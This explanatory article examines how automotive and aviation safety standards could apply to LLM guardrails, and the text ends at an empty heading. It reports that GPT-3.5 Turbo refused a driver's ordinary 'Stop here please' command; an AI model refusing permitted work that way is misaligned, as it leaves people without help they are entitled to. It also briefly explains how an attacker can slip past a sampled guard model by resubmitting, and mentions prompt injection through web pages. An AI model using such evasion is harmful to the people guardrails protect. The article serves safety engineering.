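# Applying ISO 26262 and DO-178C to the development of LLM guardrails

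## What guardrails are and what the two standards ask for

Guardrails are software components that keep a large language model (LLM) within set limits while people use it. A guardrail is separate from the LLM it monitors, which is called the primary model. It inspects the primary model's inputs, outputs or requested actions, and can block, change or escalate them to a person.

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and DO-178C is the main document aviation authorities use to approve airborne software. Both describe how a developer should specify, build, check and release software whose failure could hurt someone, and both predate the wide use of LLMs. A 2024 position paper proposed building LLM guardrails by the same kind of process. How far developers can apply this idea depends on what kind of component a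 guardrail is and what the standards require of a component.

### How a guardrail works

Guardrails became common partly because many companies deploy LLMs that they cannot retrain. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) says that the models' size and closed source lead developers towards controls that treat the model as a black box. It defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as the model's input or output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

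*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual layout, in which one module sits before the primary model and another after it. The input module can reject a question about making explosives before it reaches the primary model. If the question gets through and the primary model produces a harmful answer, the output module can tone the answer down or replace it with a prepared safe reply. Because the guardrail is separate from the primary model, a developer can deploy or change the guardrail without retraining the LLM.

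Guardrails differ in how they reach a decision. A rule filter is hand-written code, such as an allow-list, a keyword table or a numeric limit. AgentSpec, which *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reviews, gives engineers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action, and the software evaluates it while an agent (an LLM that can use tools) is running. A guard model uses a trained neural network, often a language model, to decide. For example, LlamaFirewall uses trained classifiers to detect prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the model's input) and LLMs to detect misaligned behaviour, according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026).

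Guardrails also differ in what they inspect. Many read only text, while others check tool calls, the structured requests an LLM sends to have other software do something, such as cancel a booking or move money. A text filter may not control these actions. Llama Guard, Meta's widely known guard model, classifies content but does not authorise tool calls, as *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The Open Agent Passport, also among the systems in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, intercepts each tool call before execution, compares it with declared policies and signs a record of the result. Under restrictive policies it reportedly let no attack succeed, with a median delay of 53 milliseconds. It is a rule filter, but a guard model can also check tool calls.

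Hong and colleagues measured what hand-written checks can add. In one of their test cases, an airline agent must not cancel a flight the passenger has already flown. The LLM may ignore this rule if it appears only in the prompt, but a check inside the cancellation function would block the cancellation. On the benchmark that includes this agent, replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Across three benchmarks, simple code or related techniques could enforce 74% of the requirements, and nearly all of those needed only lightweight checks. This figure applies to agents with a bounded task and written rules. Rule filters cannot enforce unwritten requirements, and 85% of the 80 agent safety benchmarks the team reviewed stated no requirement precise enough to verify.

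### An invented example: an in-car assistant

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An LLM assistant runs in 500,000 cars and receives 1 million requests a day, or two per car. One request in 10,000 is hazardous, meaning an unguarded response could contribute to an injury. That makes 100 hazardous requests a day (36,500 a year) and 999,900 harmless ones a day. The assistant has two guardrails: a rule filter that limits which vehicle functions the LLM may call and when, and a guard model that blocks dangerous advice.

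Suppose a driver at 110 km/h asks the assistant to fold in the door mirrors because they whistle. The guard model checks the request and lets it pass because the wording contains nothing alarming. The primary model converts the request into a call to the mirror function. The rule filter checks the function against its list, which permits folding only at a standstill, then reads the car's speed and blocks the call. The primary model drafts an explanation, and the guard model checks it before the car plays it aloud.

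Another driver says she is nodding off with an hour still to go and asks how to stay awake. The rule filter does not apply because the request involves no vehicle function. If the primary model drafts a list of tricks to help her keep driving, only the guard model can flag the list as dangerous and replace it with advice to stop and rest.

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of hazardous items that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. If both rates were 1%, the assistant's guardrails would let through one hazardous request a day and block almost 10,000 harmless ones.

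Talk2Drive, an open-source research prototype, uses one model to transcribe the driver's speech and an LLM to convert the words into a command that actuates the vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four LLMs in this system, with 30 spoken commands each. When the speaker said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to assist. Thirty commands are too few to establish how often this happens, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The refusal came from the primary model, not a guardrail, but it illustrates why guardrail designers cannot assume that blocking a request is always the safe choice in a car. Delay also matters, and any guardrail in the path adds to it. Three of the LLMs took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average from speech to command, and the slowest single response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took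 105 seconds.

### ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the automotive derivative of IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It covers functional safety, which concerns the hazards that arise when such systems malfunction. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018) describes the first edition, which had ten parts and covered series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, published in 2018, has twelve parts and also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles.

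Part 1 of the second edition of ISO 26262 defines the vocabulary, and Part 2 covers safety management. Part 3 covers the concept phase, in which a team analyses hazards and sets safety goals. Parts 4, 5 and 6 cover development at the system, hardware and software levels, and Part 7 covers the product from manufacture to decommissioning. The remaining parts contain supporting processes, safety analysis methods, and guidelines, including separate ones for semiconductors and motorcycles. A guardrail is software, so Part 6 is the most directly relevant, but the hazard analysis in Part 3 determines how strictly Part 6 applies.

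The standard organizes development as a V-model, a lifecycle that pairs each stage of specification and design with a stage of testing. Work moves down the left arm from general goals to code, then up the right arm from small tests to large ones. The invented assistant's mirror rule would go through these stages roughly as follows.

| Left arm | Content for the mirror rule | Paired stage on the right arm |
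|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The assistant must not take away the driver's rear view while the car is moving | Validation in the vehicle |
| Software safety requirement | Refuse the folding command unless the speed is zero | Test of the complete software against the requirement |
| Software architecture | The rule filter receives the speed signal before the mirror controller receives any call | Integration test |
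| Unit design and code | The function refuses at 1 km/h, at 110 km/h and when the speed value is missing | Unit test |

Most of the right arm is verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements. Validation, at the top, checks that the requirements and the finished system meet people's needs in real use. A rule filter could pass every unit test and still fail validation if, for instance, the team forgot that a driver at a standstill may be about to pull out into traffic.

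The rigour required at each stage depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A (lowest) to D (highest) that a team derives from the severity of a hazard, the exposure to it and the driver's chance of controlling it. Functions below A are marked QM and need only ordinary quality management. The standard's tables list methods, such as kinds of review or test, and show whether each is highly recommended, recommended or without a recommendation at each ASIL. For example, Part 6 recommends modified condition/decision coverage at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at D. This is a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the conditions in the code. A team that departs from the tables has to write down its rationale.

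No authority certifies car equipment against ISO 26262. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French industrial and research bodies, explains that a new vehicle model must conform to national and international norms, but manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily, if only for its commercial advantages. The paper summarizes the standard's principles for software as managing requirements rigorously, keeping them traceable (recording links from each requirement to the code and tests that answer it), refining general requirements into detailed ones, testing at several levels, and controlling the versions of everything produced. The standard covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, which come from design faults in hardware or software. It does not cover functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation,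 which a companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses.

### DO-178C

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, jointly completed DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) in 2011. Its software levels, which aviation engineers call Development Assurance Levels (DALs), run in the opposite direction from the automotive grades, with A as the strictest. The level depends on the worst effect that a failure of the software could have on the aircraft and the people in it.

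| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
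| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the project must demonstrate, such as the source code's compliance with the detailed requirements. DO-178C largely lets the project's planners decide how to reach each objective, and they define the activities and the criteria for starting and finishing each process. The standard does not prescribe a programming language or coding style, but *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a project must define coding standards and keep to them. Some objectives, however, come close to prescribing a method. At levels A to C, they include set degrees of structural coverage, which is the extent to which tests based on the requirements exercise the structure of the code.

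Where an objective in the table requires independence, someone other than the item's author must verify it, and the project has to document this separation. The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, from 26 to 62. It rises by only nine between C and A, but the number requiring independence rises from 5 to 30, so the main added demand at the strictest levels is that someone else check the work.

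In a 2017 advisory circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. An applicant for certification who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The European aviation agency also accepts alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

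DO-178C also applies only after earlier safety work. Delseny and colleagues describe a sequence in which engineers define the aircraft's functions, assess how severe the loss of each would be, and then assign the resulting assurance level to the software. A guardrail developer would therefore have to settle many questions that aircraft engineers have already answered by the time they use DO-178C, above all which outputs count as dangerous.

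A higher ASIL in ISO 26262 strengthens the recommendation for particular methods, while a higher software level in DO-178C adds objectives and independent checks. This difference could matter for a guard model, because its decisions come from learned weights rather than readable instructions. Under DO-178C, the developer might argue that a new kind of evidence meets an existing objective, while under ISO 26262 they would more often have to justify leaving out a method that a table highly recommends.

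### The proposal of Dong and colleagues

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, mainly argues that guardrails, like safety-critical software, need a systematic process covering the whole development cycle. It lists the stages as specification, design, implementation, integration, verification, validation and production release, and cites "industrial standards such as ISO-26262 and DO-178B/C" for them (DO-178B is the earlier version of DO-178C). *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), who are largely the same team, repeats the proposal in almost the same words.

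Dong and colleagues argue that the difficulty of building a guardrail is often in establishing what it should do, since regulations differ between countries and domains differ in what they count as harmful. For example, a guardrail for crime prevention cannot treat the words "guns" and "crime" as warning signs. Toxicity and fairness are hard to define precisely without a concrete context, and Dong and colleagues see no valid justification for the common practice of setting a threshold on a predicted toxicity score. Requirements also conflict, since a stricter guardrail tends to make an assistant less useful. The tools in use in 2024 applied each rule separately and had no clear way to resolve conflicts between rules.

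They also examined three open-source tools, Llama Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, and concluded that these supply basic infrastructure but don't show how to build a satisfactory guardrail from it. A defence tested only against known attacks remains open to stronger ones, which could lead to an endless cycle of attack and repair. They therefore want guarantees with a stated bound.

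The short section on the development lifecycle suggests using the V-model to connect each development process with its testing activities. To test a single requirement, it proposes statistical certification, which shows with a stated level of confidence that the guardrail meets a specified standard. One technique it names is randomized smoothing, in which the developer adds random changes to an input many times, takes the classifier's majority verdict, and calculates how far an attacker could alter the input without changing that verdict. For requirements that conflict, it also proposes using the Pareto front, the set of designs in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. For the in-car assistant, that set might contain several guard models, each with a lower miss rate and a higher false alarm rate than the last. The final element is a safety argument, which organises the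 reasoning and evidence and communicates them to the product's stakeholders.

This is a sensible direction, but the engineering still has to be done. The paper names the two standards in its introduction but maps no clause of either to a guardrail. It sets no target for a miss rate and assigns no integrity level, which would determine how much rigour a given guardrail needs. It also doesn't discuss what should replace a code review or a coverage measurement when the component is a neural network. Randomized smoothing fills only part of that gap, because its bound applies to limited changes around a known input, and the sleepy driver may phrase her question unlike anything in the test set.

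None of the closest later studies supplies the missing mapping, though one may exist elsewhere, for example in a manufacturer's internal documents. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) assigns guardrail tasks to lifecycle stages, from setting objectives to verification and validation. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) arranges governance duties along the LLM lifecycle, but takes them from the EU AI Act, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument for LLM control of a vehicle in which putting guardrails in place is one step. They draw on ISO 21448 and on ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document for AI in road vehicles, and they mark the part about a safety monitor as incomplete.

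Two members of the original team have since co-written a critique of the proposal, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026). They call the proposal the most systematic design of its type, but object that it treats the guardrail as a single filter on the LLM's input and output. They argue that whether an agent acts safely depends on facts that become available at different times: the user's intent and the applicable policy before anything happens, the state of the surroundings once sensors have reported, and the physical motion only during execution. They conclude that at least three separately certified layers are needed. That number depends on how they divide up the information, and another division might give a different one. It is harder to dispute that the relevant facts become available at different times.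 In the mirror example, inspecting the driver's words could not reveal that the car was moving at 110 km/h.

Older work also examines ISO 26262 for machine learning in general. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) credits Salay and colleagues with analyzing the standard and proposing ways to adapt it. Borg and colleagues held a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, who confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. Their work dealt with perception by cameras and other sensors, where the network classifies what is on the road, but a guard model is also a neural network and faces the same difficulty.

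## In what sense a guardrail is probabilistic

The word "probabilistic" covers several properties of guard models, and not all of them conflict with ISO 26262 or DO-178C. A common argument against building guardrails to these standards is that the standards assume deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, and guard models are not deterministic, so the standards do not apply to them. Delseny and colleagues come close to stating these premises when they call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical software essentially deterministic, though they treat the difference as a problem for certification to solve. *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, a 2025 talk by Ramesh, a General Motors researcher, lists "probabilistic" among the problems of AI components, alongside hallucination and an accuracy of 70–90%.

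### Four meanings of the word

A guardrail can be probabilistic because its output is sampled at random. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. An LLM judge, a guard model that writes its verdict as text, may therefore answer "unsafe" on one run and "safe" on the next for the same input. If a judge flags the list of tricks for staying awake in nine runs out of ten, running it three times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of missing the list from 10% to 2.8%.

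"Probabilistic" can also refer to small numerical differences between runs. These can change a model's answer even when the developer has switched sampling off.

In a third sense, a guardrail is probabilistic because the developer knows its errors only as a rate, such as a 1% miss rate. The model can have such a rate without behaving randomly. With fixed weights and no sampling, the sleepy driver's exact wording either always gets through or never does, and chance enters only through which wording she uses. Running the model three times on the same wording would not help, because it would repeat any mistake it made the first time.

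Finally, a miss rate describes the requests used to measure it, and drivers may later ask for different things. An attacker can also choose his requests. If he finds one wording among the missed 1%, a deterministic guard model will let it through every time. Sampling gives little protection either. If he submits the same request 20 times to the judge that misses it once in ten runs, he has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

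### Why identical requests can get different answers

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round the result of each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

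A server usually processes requests from several users together, as a batch. The batch size affects how the graphics chip divides up its sums, and so the order in which it adds. Users cannot control how many other people are using the server, so from their side the result varies. Thinking Machines Lab showed that when an LLM answers a request, the same batch gives the same result every time. The variation therefore does not come from parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

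The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

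These experiments used a general-purpose model, so they do not show how often rounding would flip a safety verdict. If a guard model returns a single score, a tiny difference matters only when the score is close to the blocking threshold. A judge that writes its reasoning before the verdict is more sensitive to rounding, because one changed token early in the reasoning can alter everything after it.

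vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running LLMs on servers, now offer modes that are meant to remove this variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them against a strict definition. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator must produce scores that match to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category, and even the best of them gave different scores in 40 of the 296 comparisons that varied the batch. Batch size is only one cause, since servers also split long prompts into chunks and reuse stored results from earlier requests. The team's own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the team backed it with a machine-checked proof that takes the compiler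 and the chip on trust. It runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Other groups are trying to make reproducible inference faster. *CoRun* (2026) reports that kernels unaffected by batch size took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long on three common operations, and instead pads batches to a fixed shape. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text the fast way, checks it and rolls back whatever fails the check. *BlockLock* (2026) enforces reproducibility only for the requests that need it, which might suit a server that runs a guard model alongside ordinary chat. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem", and the results so far support that for a fixed installation. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, exact equality depends on holding the model, software and device constant, and many deployments mix several types of chip.

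### The standards' own categories

ISO 26262 covers systematic failures and random hardware failures. Model Engineers' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* paraphrases the standard's definitions. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can eliminate it. A random hardware failure occurs unpredictably during a part's life and follows a probability distribution, as when a memory chip wears out.

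Systematic failures occur with probability 1 once certain conditions hold, according to an ISO technical report quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry. Those conditions may be very rare, so a systematic failure need not happen often.

ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality") uses the term functional insufficiency for the cause of harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO (2022) defines it as either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. The insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No part has broken, but the system could not classify objects well enough in that scene. ISO says such problems are relevant to machine learning.

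The table applies these categories to three guardrails that should catch the driver who is nodding off.

| Guardrail | Same verdict for the same input? | Why her request might get through | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword table | Yes | The specification never mentioned "nodding off" | Functional insufficiency (specification) |
| | | The specification listed the phrase, but the programmer left it out | Systematic fault |
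| Guard model with fixed weights and no sampling | Yes, if the developer also controls the numerical differences | The model scores her wording as harmless | Functional insufficiency (performance) |
| LLM judge that samples its verdict | No | The model favours "unsafe", but the random draw gives "safe" | No clear category; closest to a functional insufficiency |

A failing memory chip could also corrupt any of the three, which would be a random hardware failure. The judge's unlucky draw also follows a probability distribution, but no hardware has failed and the software has done what its designer intended. The developer can remove the draw by changing a setting, so it makes more sense to treat it as a design decision.

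The boundary between systematic faults and functional insufficiencies is less firm than the table suggests. According to ISO 21448, one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but the standard separates them because the remedies differ. Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and guard against departures from it, while those applying ISO 21448 examine whether the intended function is itself safe.

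ISO 21448 is also an imperfect fit for a guardrail that reads text. It is intended for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for an accurate picture of the vehicle's situation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Its approach would cover a tired driver's odd phrasing, but probably not a passenger who tricks the assistant for fun. Hidden instructions in a web page that the assistant reads fit better under ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. The same weakness in a guard model can therefore fall under different standards, depending on who supplied the text and why.

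### How far the argument holds

Developers can often make a guard model deterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two remedies. A fixed seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, makes sampling repeatable, and kernels whose results do not depend on batch size address the numerical differences. A guard model can usually do without sampling, since it needs to produce a verdict rather than varied conversation. If it runs on the car's computer and handles one request at a time, the batch size also stays constant. The developer would still have to keep the software version fixed and test for the other causes that Qin and colleagues found. The stochastic element that Delseny and colleagues describe is in the learning, and they consider only models that finish learning before they enter service.

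Reproducibility is useful in a safety process because a tester can replay a failed case to confirm that a repair worked, and an investigator can rerun the request that preceded an accident. But reproducible verdicts can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that is perfectly deterministic because it always returns zeros. A guardrail that allows everything would also be deterministic, with a miss rate of 100%.

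Braband and Schäbe, safety specialists at Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, write in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that functional safety standards treat software as deterministic and subject only to systematic errors, which a developer reduces to an acceptable level by following the software requirements. The standards therefore assume both that software repeats its behaviour and that careful development can find and remove most of its faults. Reproducible inference satisfies only the first assumption.

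### Faults that a developer cannot remove one by one

If the keyword table misses "nodding off", an engineer can see that the phrase is absent and add it. She can predict the effect, because the new row affects only requests that contain the phrase. A guard model has no such row, and she cannot find out which phrasings it misses by reading its millions or billions of weights. She can retrain it with added examples of sleepy drivers, but retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other requests, so it may fix this miss and create another.

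Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a trained model. The type of model may be unable to represent the correct function. The training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, so the function that fits them best may not be the one that fits reality best. Training may also stop before it finds the function that best fits the data. All three can contribute to one wrong verdict from a guardrail, and none corresponds to a line of code that a reviewer could mark as wrong.

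ISO 26262 and DO-178C both rely on removing software faults instead of calculating how often they cause failures. A safety analyst can enter a probability of failure for a pump or a memory chip, but cannot derive one for a program from the DO-178C level it meets. According to Model Engineers, ISO 26262's analysis of systematic failures likewise does not cover how probable they are.

Conventional software also has a failure rate in use. Suppose the speed signal rounds down to whole kilometres per hour, so the mirror filter reads zero while the car creeps forward at 0.6 km/h. The filter will then wrongly allow any request to fold the mirrors. If one mirror request in 5,000 arrives while a car is creeping, that is the filter's failure rate. In a town with tight parking, the rate might be one in 1,000. The code is the same in both places, so the difference comes from the inputs. Safety engineers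 have long studied such rates. The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on when to stop the operational testing of safety-critical software.

A guard model therefore differs from other software in what the developer can do about failures, since both can have a failure rate. In the mirror filter, she can correct the rounding and remove that source of failure completely. With a guard model, she will probably release a component that she knows still makes mistakes, so she has to state how often it makes them and support the figure with tests. The software requirements of the two standards have no natural place for that figure.

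Braband and Schäbe propose counting a learned component's errors against the budget that a safety standard allows for dangerous random failures. One advantage is that the developer would have to state the error rate openly, but the budget is small. For a component whose safety rests on its record in use, they cite a minimum of 3 million hours without failure at the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508 and 300 million at the highest. If each of the 500,000 cars in the invented fleet drives for an hour a day, the fleet reaches 3 million hours in six days. With a miss rate of 1%, the assistant's guard model would let through about six hazardous requests in that time.

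The proposal also treats a guard model's errors as more like hardware failures than they are. When a memory chip wears out in one car, the chips in other cars usually keep working, but if a guard model misses a particular wording, every car with the same model and settings will miss it too.

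## Hazards and integrity levels for a guardrail

ISO 26262 and DO-178C both base a component's integrity level on the harm that could follow if the component failed in a particular vehicle or aircraft. The same guard model could therefore need a strict level in a car but may need none in a shop's chatbot, where it keeps the replies polite.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, provides the clearest way to classify a guardrail. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) explains that the standard starts from a piece of equipment and its control system. If the two pose too much risk, engineers add safety functions to reduce it, preferably in a separate system. In the invented car, the mirrors and lights are the equipment, the primary model is part of the control system, and the guardrails are safety functions.

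A guardrail is therefore safety-critical if the developer relies on it to reduce a risk of injury to a tolerable level. If the mirror controller already prevents the mirrors from folding while the car is moving, the assistant's rule filter could fail without hurting anyone, and it would need no integrity level for that hazard. Braband and Schäbe similarly argue that the level for speech recognition depends on what the system does with the result and whether a safe backup exists.

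### Rating a vehicle function

In the concept phase of ISO 26262, the team defines the item (the system under study), analyses its hazards and assesses their risk, and then drafts a functional safety concept (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018). Here the item is the assistant, its guardrails and the vehicle functions the assistant can call.

In the second step, the team lists what could go wrong and combines each hazard with a driving situation to form a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of lights going out on a dark, winding country road.

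In a similar case in China on 25 February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 told the car to switch off all the reading lights, and it switched off the headlights too. The car hit the crash barrier seconds later. The driver had tried to turn the headlights back on by voice, but the system answered that the function was not available, according to the Bulgarian newspaper report *Бъг в гласова команда изключва светлините по време на движение* (24 Chasa), which adds that the driver was unhurt. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that after an update, drivers can switch off the headlights only by hand. When owners of other electric cars tested their own, most explicit headlight commands failed, but on some models a vague command about all the lights worked. It is unclear whether an LLM interpreted the Z20 driver's words, but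 the weakness matters for guardrails either way, because a filter that inspects the wording can miss a dangerous command that a filter on the resulting function call would catch.

The team then rates each hazardous event on three scales. The table rates the event in which the assistant folds the mirrors at 110 km/h, using the classes in Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

| Factor | Classes | Rating for the mirrors | Reason |
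|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1 light or moderate injuries; S2 severe injuries, survival probable; S3 survival uncertain | S2 | A driver who changes lanes without mirrors could hit another car |
| Exposure | E1 very low to E4 high probability of the situation | E4 | People drive at speed on most days |
| Controllability | C1 simple; C2 normal; C3 difficult or impossible | C2 | Most drivers would notice, stay in lane and slow down |

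The standard's table for combining the ratings gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C, 10 is D, and anything lower is QM. The mirrors score 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B. That seems reasonable, since Lohn lists the loss of a rear-view camera among typical ASIL B failures.

Each rating is a judgement, and changing one by a single class changes the ASIL. If the team decided that many drivers would not cope (C3), the mirrors would need ASIL C. If it also expected life-threatening crashes (S3), they would need ASIL D.

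Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, here driving at speed, not how often someone asks for folded mirrors. A team could mistakenly enter a low exposure because only one in 10,000 requests to the invented assistant is hazardous. The integrity level is meant to make the failure rare, so a team that lowered it because hazardous requests are rare would be assuming the result that the level is supposed to achieve.

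The safety goal for the mirrors now carries ASIL B, and so does the software that has to achieve it, unless the team splits the level between independent components. If the rule filter is the only software achieving that goal, engineers have to write and test it to ASIL B. They could also take the mirrors off the list of functions the assistant may call, much as Lynk & Co did with the headlights. The filter's list would still have to work, but it would no longer depend on a correct speed signal.

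### The same exercise in aviation

In aviation, the worst effect of a failure determines the level. Suppose a flight-deck assistant that can tune the radio changes the frequency during an approach without being asked. The crew loses contact with the controller, notices the silence and tunes the radio back. If the team judges that this adds significantly to the crew's workload, the failure is major, and the rule filter that should prevent it becomes level C software. If the assistant could also move the flaps, a wrong command near the ground could destroy the aircraft, so the filter would need level A.

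This method has no separate rating for exposure. A landing approach takes up a small part of most flights, but losing the aircraft during one is still catastrophic. The severity classes include controllability because they account for the crew's workload and ability to cope.

Lohn gives approximate failure rates for the aviation levels: one failure per billion hours for level A, one per 10 million for B, one per 100,000 for C and one per 1,000 for D. He offers them as a guide for AI designers but admits that reading the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice.

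### Dangerous advice

The guard model's hazard is harder to rate. The driver who is nodding off gets a list of tricks for staying awake, follows it and falls asleep at 110 km/h. The severity is easy enough to rate as S3, because she might not survive.

A team would normally estimate exposure from data on how people drive, such as how much of their driving they do at night. It could find out how often people drive tired, but for the hazard to occur, the driver also has to ask the assistant and rely on its answer. How often that happens depends on the assistant itself. If drivers trust it, more of them may ask it for help instead of stopping. Advice can also take effect long after the conversation, for instance when a driver remembers it a month later in a different car.

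Controllability assumes that something goes wrong with the car and the driver tries to prevent the harm. But when an assistant gives bad advice, the driver carries out the harmful action. One engineer might choose C1 because the driver can pull over at any time. Another might choose C3 because the driver is too tired to judge the advice and has just been told she can keep going. If exposure could be anything from E2 to E4, the result ranges from QM to ASIL D. The rating therefore depends mostly on how far the engineers think drivers will trust the assistant.

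The aviation method avoids the problem with exposure but can require an extreme level of assurance. If a pilot could lose the aircraft by acting on a wrong answer about ice on the wings, the guardrail for such answers would need level A, unless the team could show that the crew would check the answer against another source.

A rating is easier to defend when the use is narrower. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers first define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. Developers of automated vehicles already use such descriptions for roads and weather. Khlaaf's version for AI also covers the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, legally protected characteristics and the organisation's assets. She compares this with aviation, where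 authorities approve a particular aircraft design instead of vehicles in general.

For the assistant, "dangerous advice" covers too many situations for one rating, but "advice to a driver who reports being tired while driving" is narrow enough to study. The team could put tired volunteers in a driving simulator, give some of them bad advice and count how many stop anyway. The results would provide some evidence for the controllability rating, although volunteers may behave more carefully than drivers who want to get home.

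### Harms outside both standards

*ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary, reproduces ISO 26262's definition of harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of such harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item. The standard's concept-phase part, as published by the British standards body BSI, excludes fire, smoke, toxicity and similar hazards unless malfunctioning safety-related electronics directly cause them. DO-178C deals with effects on the aircraft and the people in it.

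Hate speech therefore gets no ASIL or DAL, however offensive it is. A privacy leak, such as the assistant reading the driver's medical messages aloud to passengers, does not get one either. Misinformation is in scope only if it could cause an injury through the vehicle or aircraft, as a false claim about safe tyre pressure might.

These exclusions cover much of what guardrails commonly filter. Neither standard has a severity class for toxicity or fairness, two of the requirements that Dong and colleagues discuss at length. A developer could still use the V-model for them, but would have to invent a grading scale to determine how much rigour to apply.

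Khlaaf adapts the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, into one possible scale with four severity categories. The top category, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability. The next, "critical", includes incitement, manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm. The developer combines the category with the hazard's frequency to get a risk index, then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until no unacceptable risk remains. In one example, Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as critical and its frequency as "occasional", with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

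The scale would let a team rank hate speech alongside injuries, but the team would still need to know how often each harm occurs. Khlaaf treats methods for estimating that frequency as out of scope. Her categories also do not correspond to ASILs, so an engineer cannot use a rating of "critical" to choose methods from ISO 26262.

### Failure rates and their denominators

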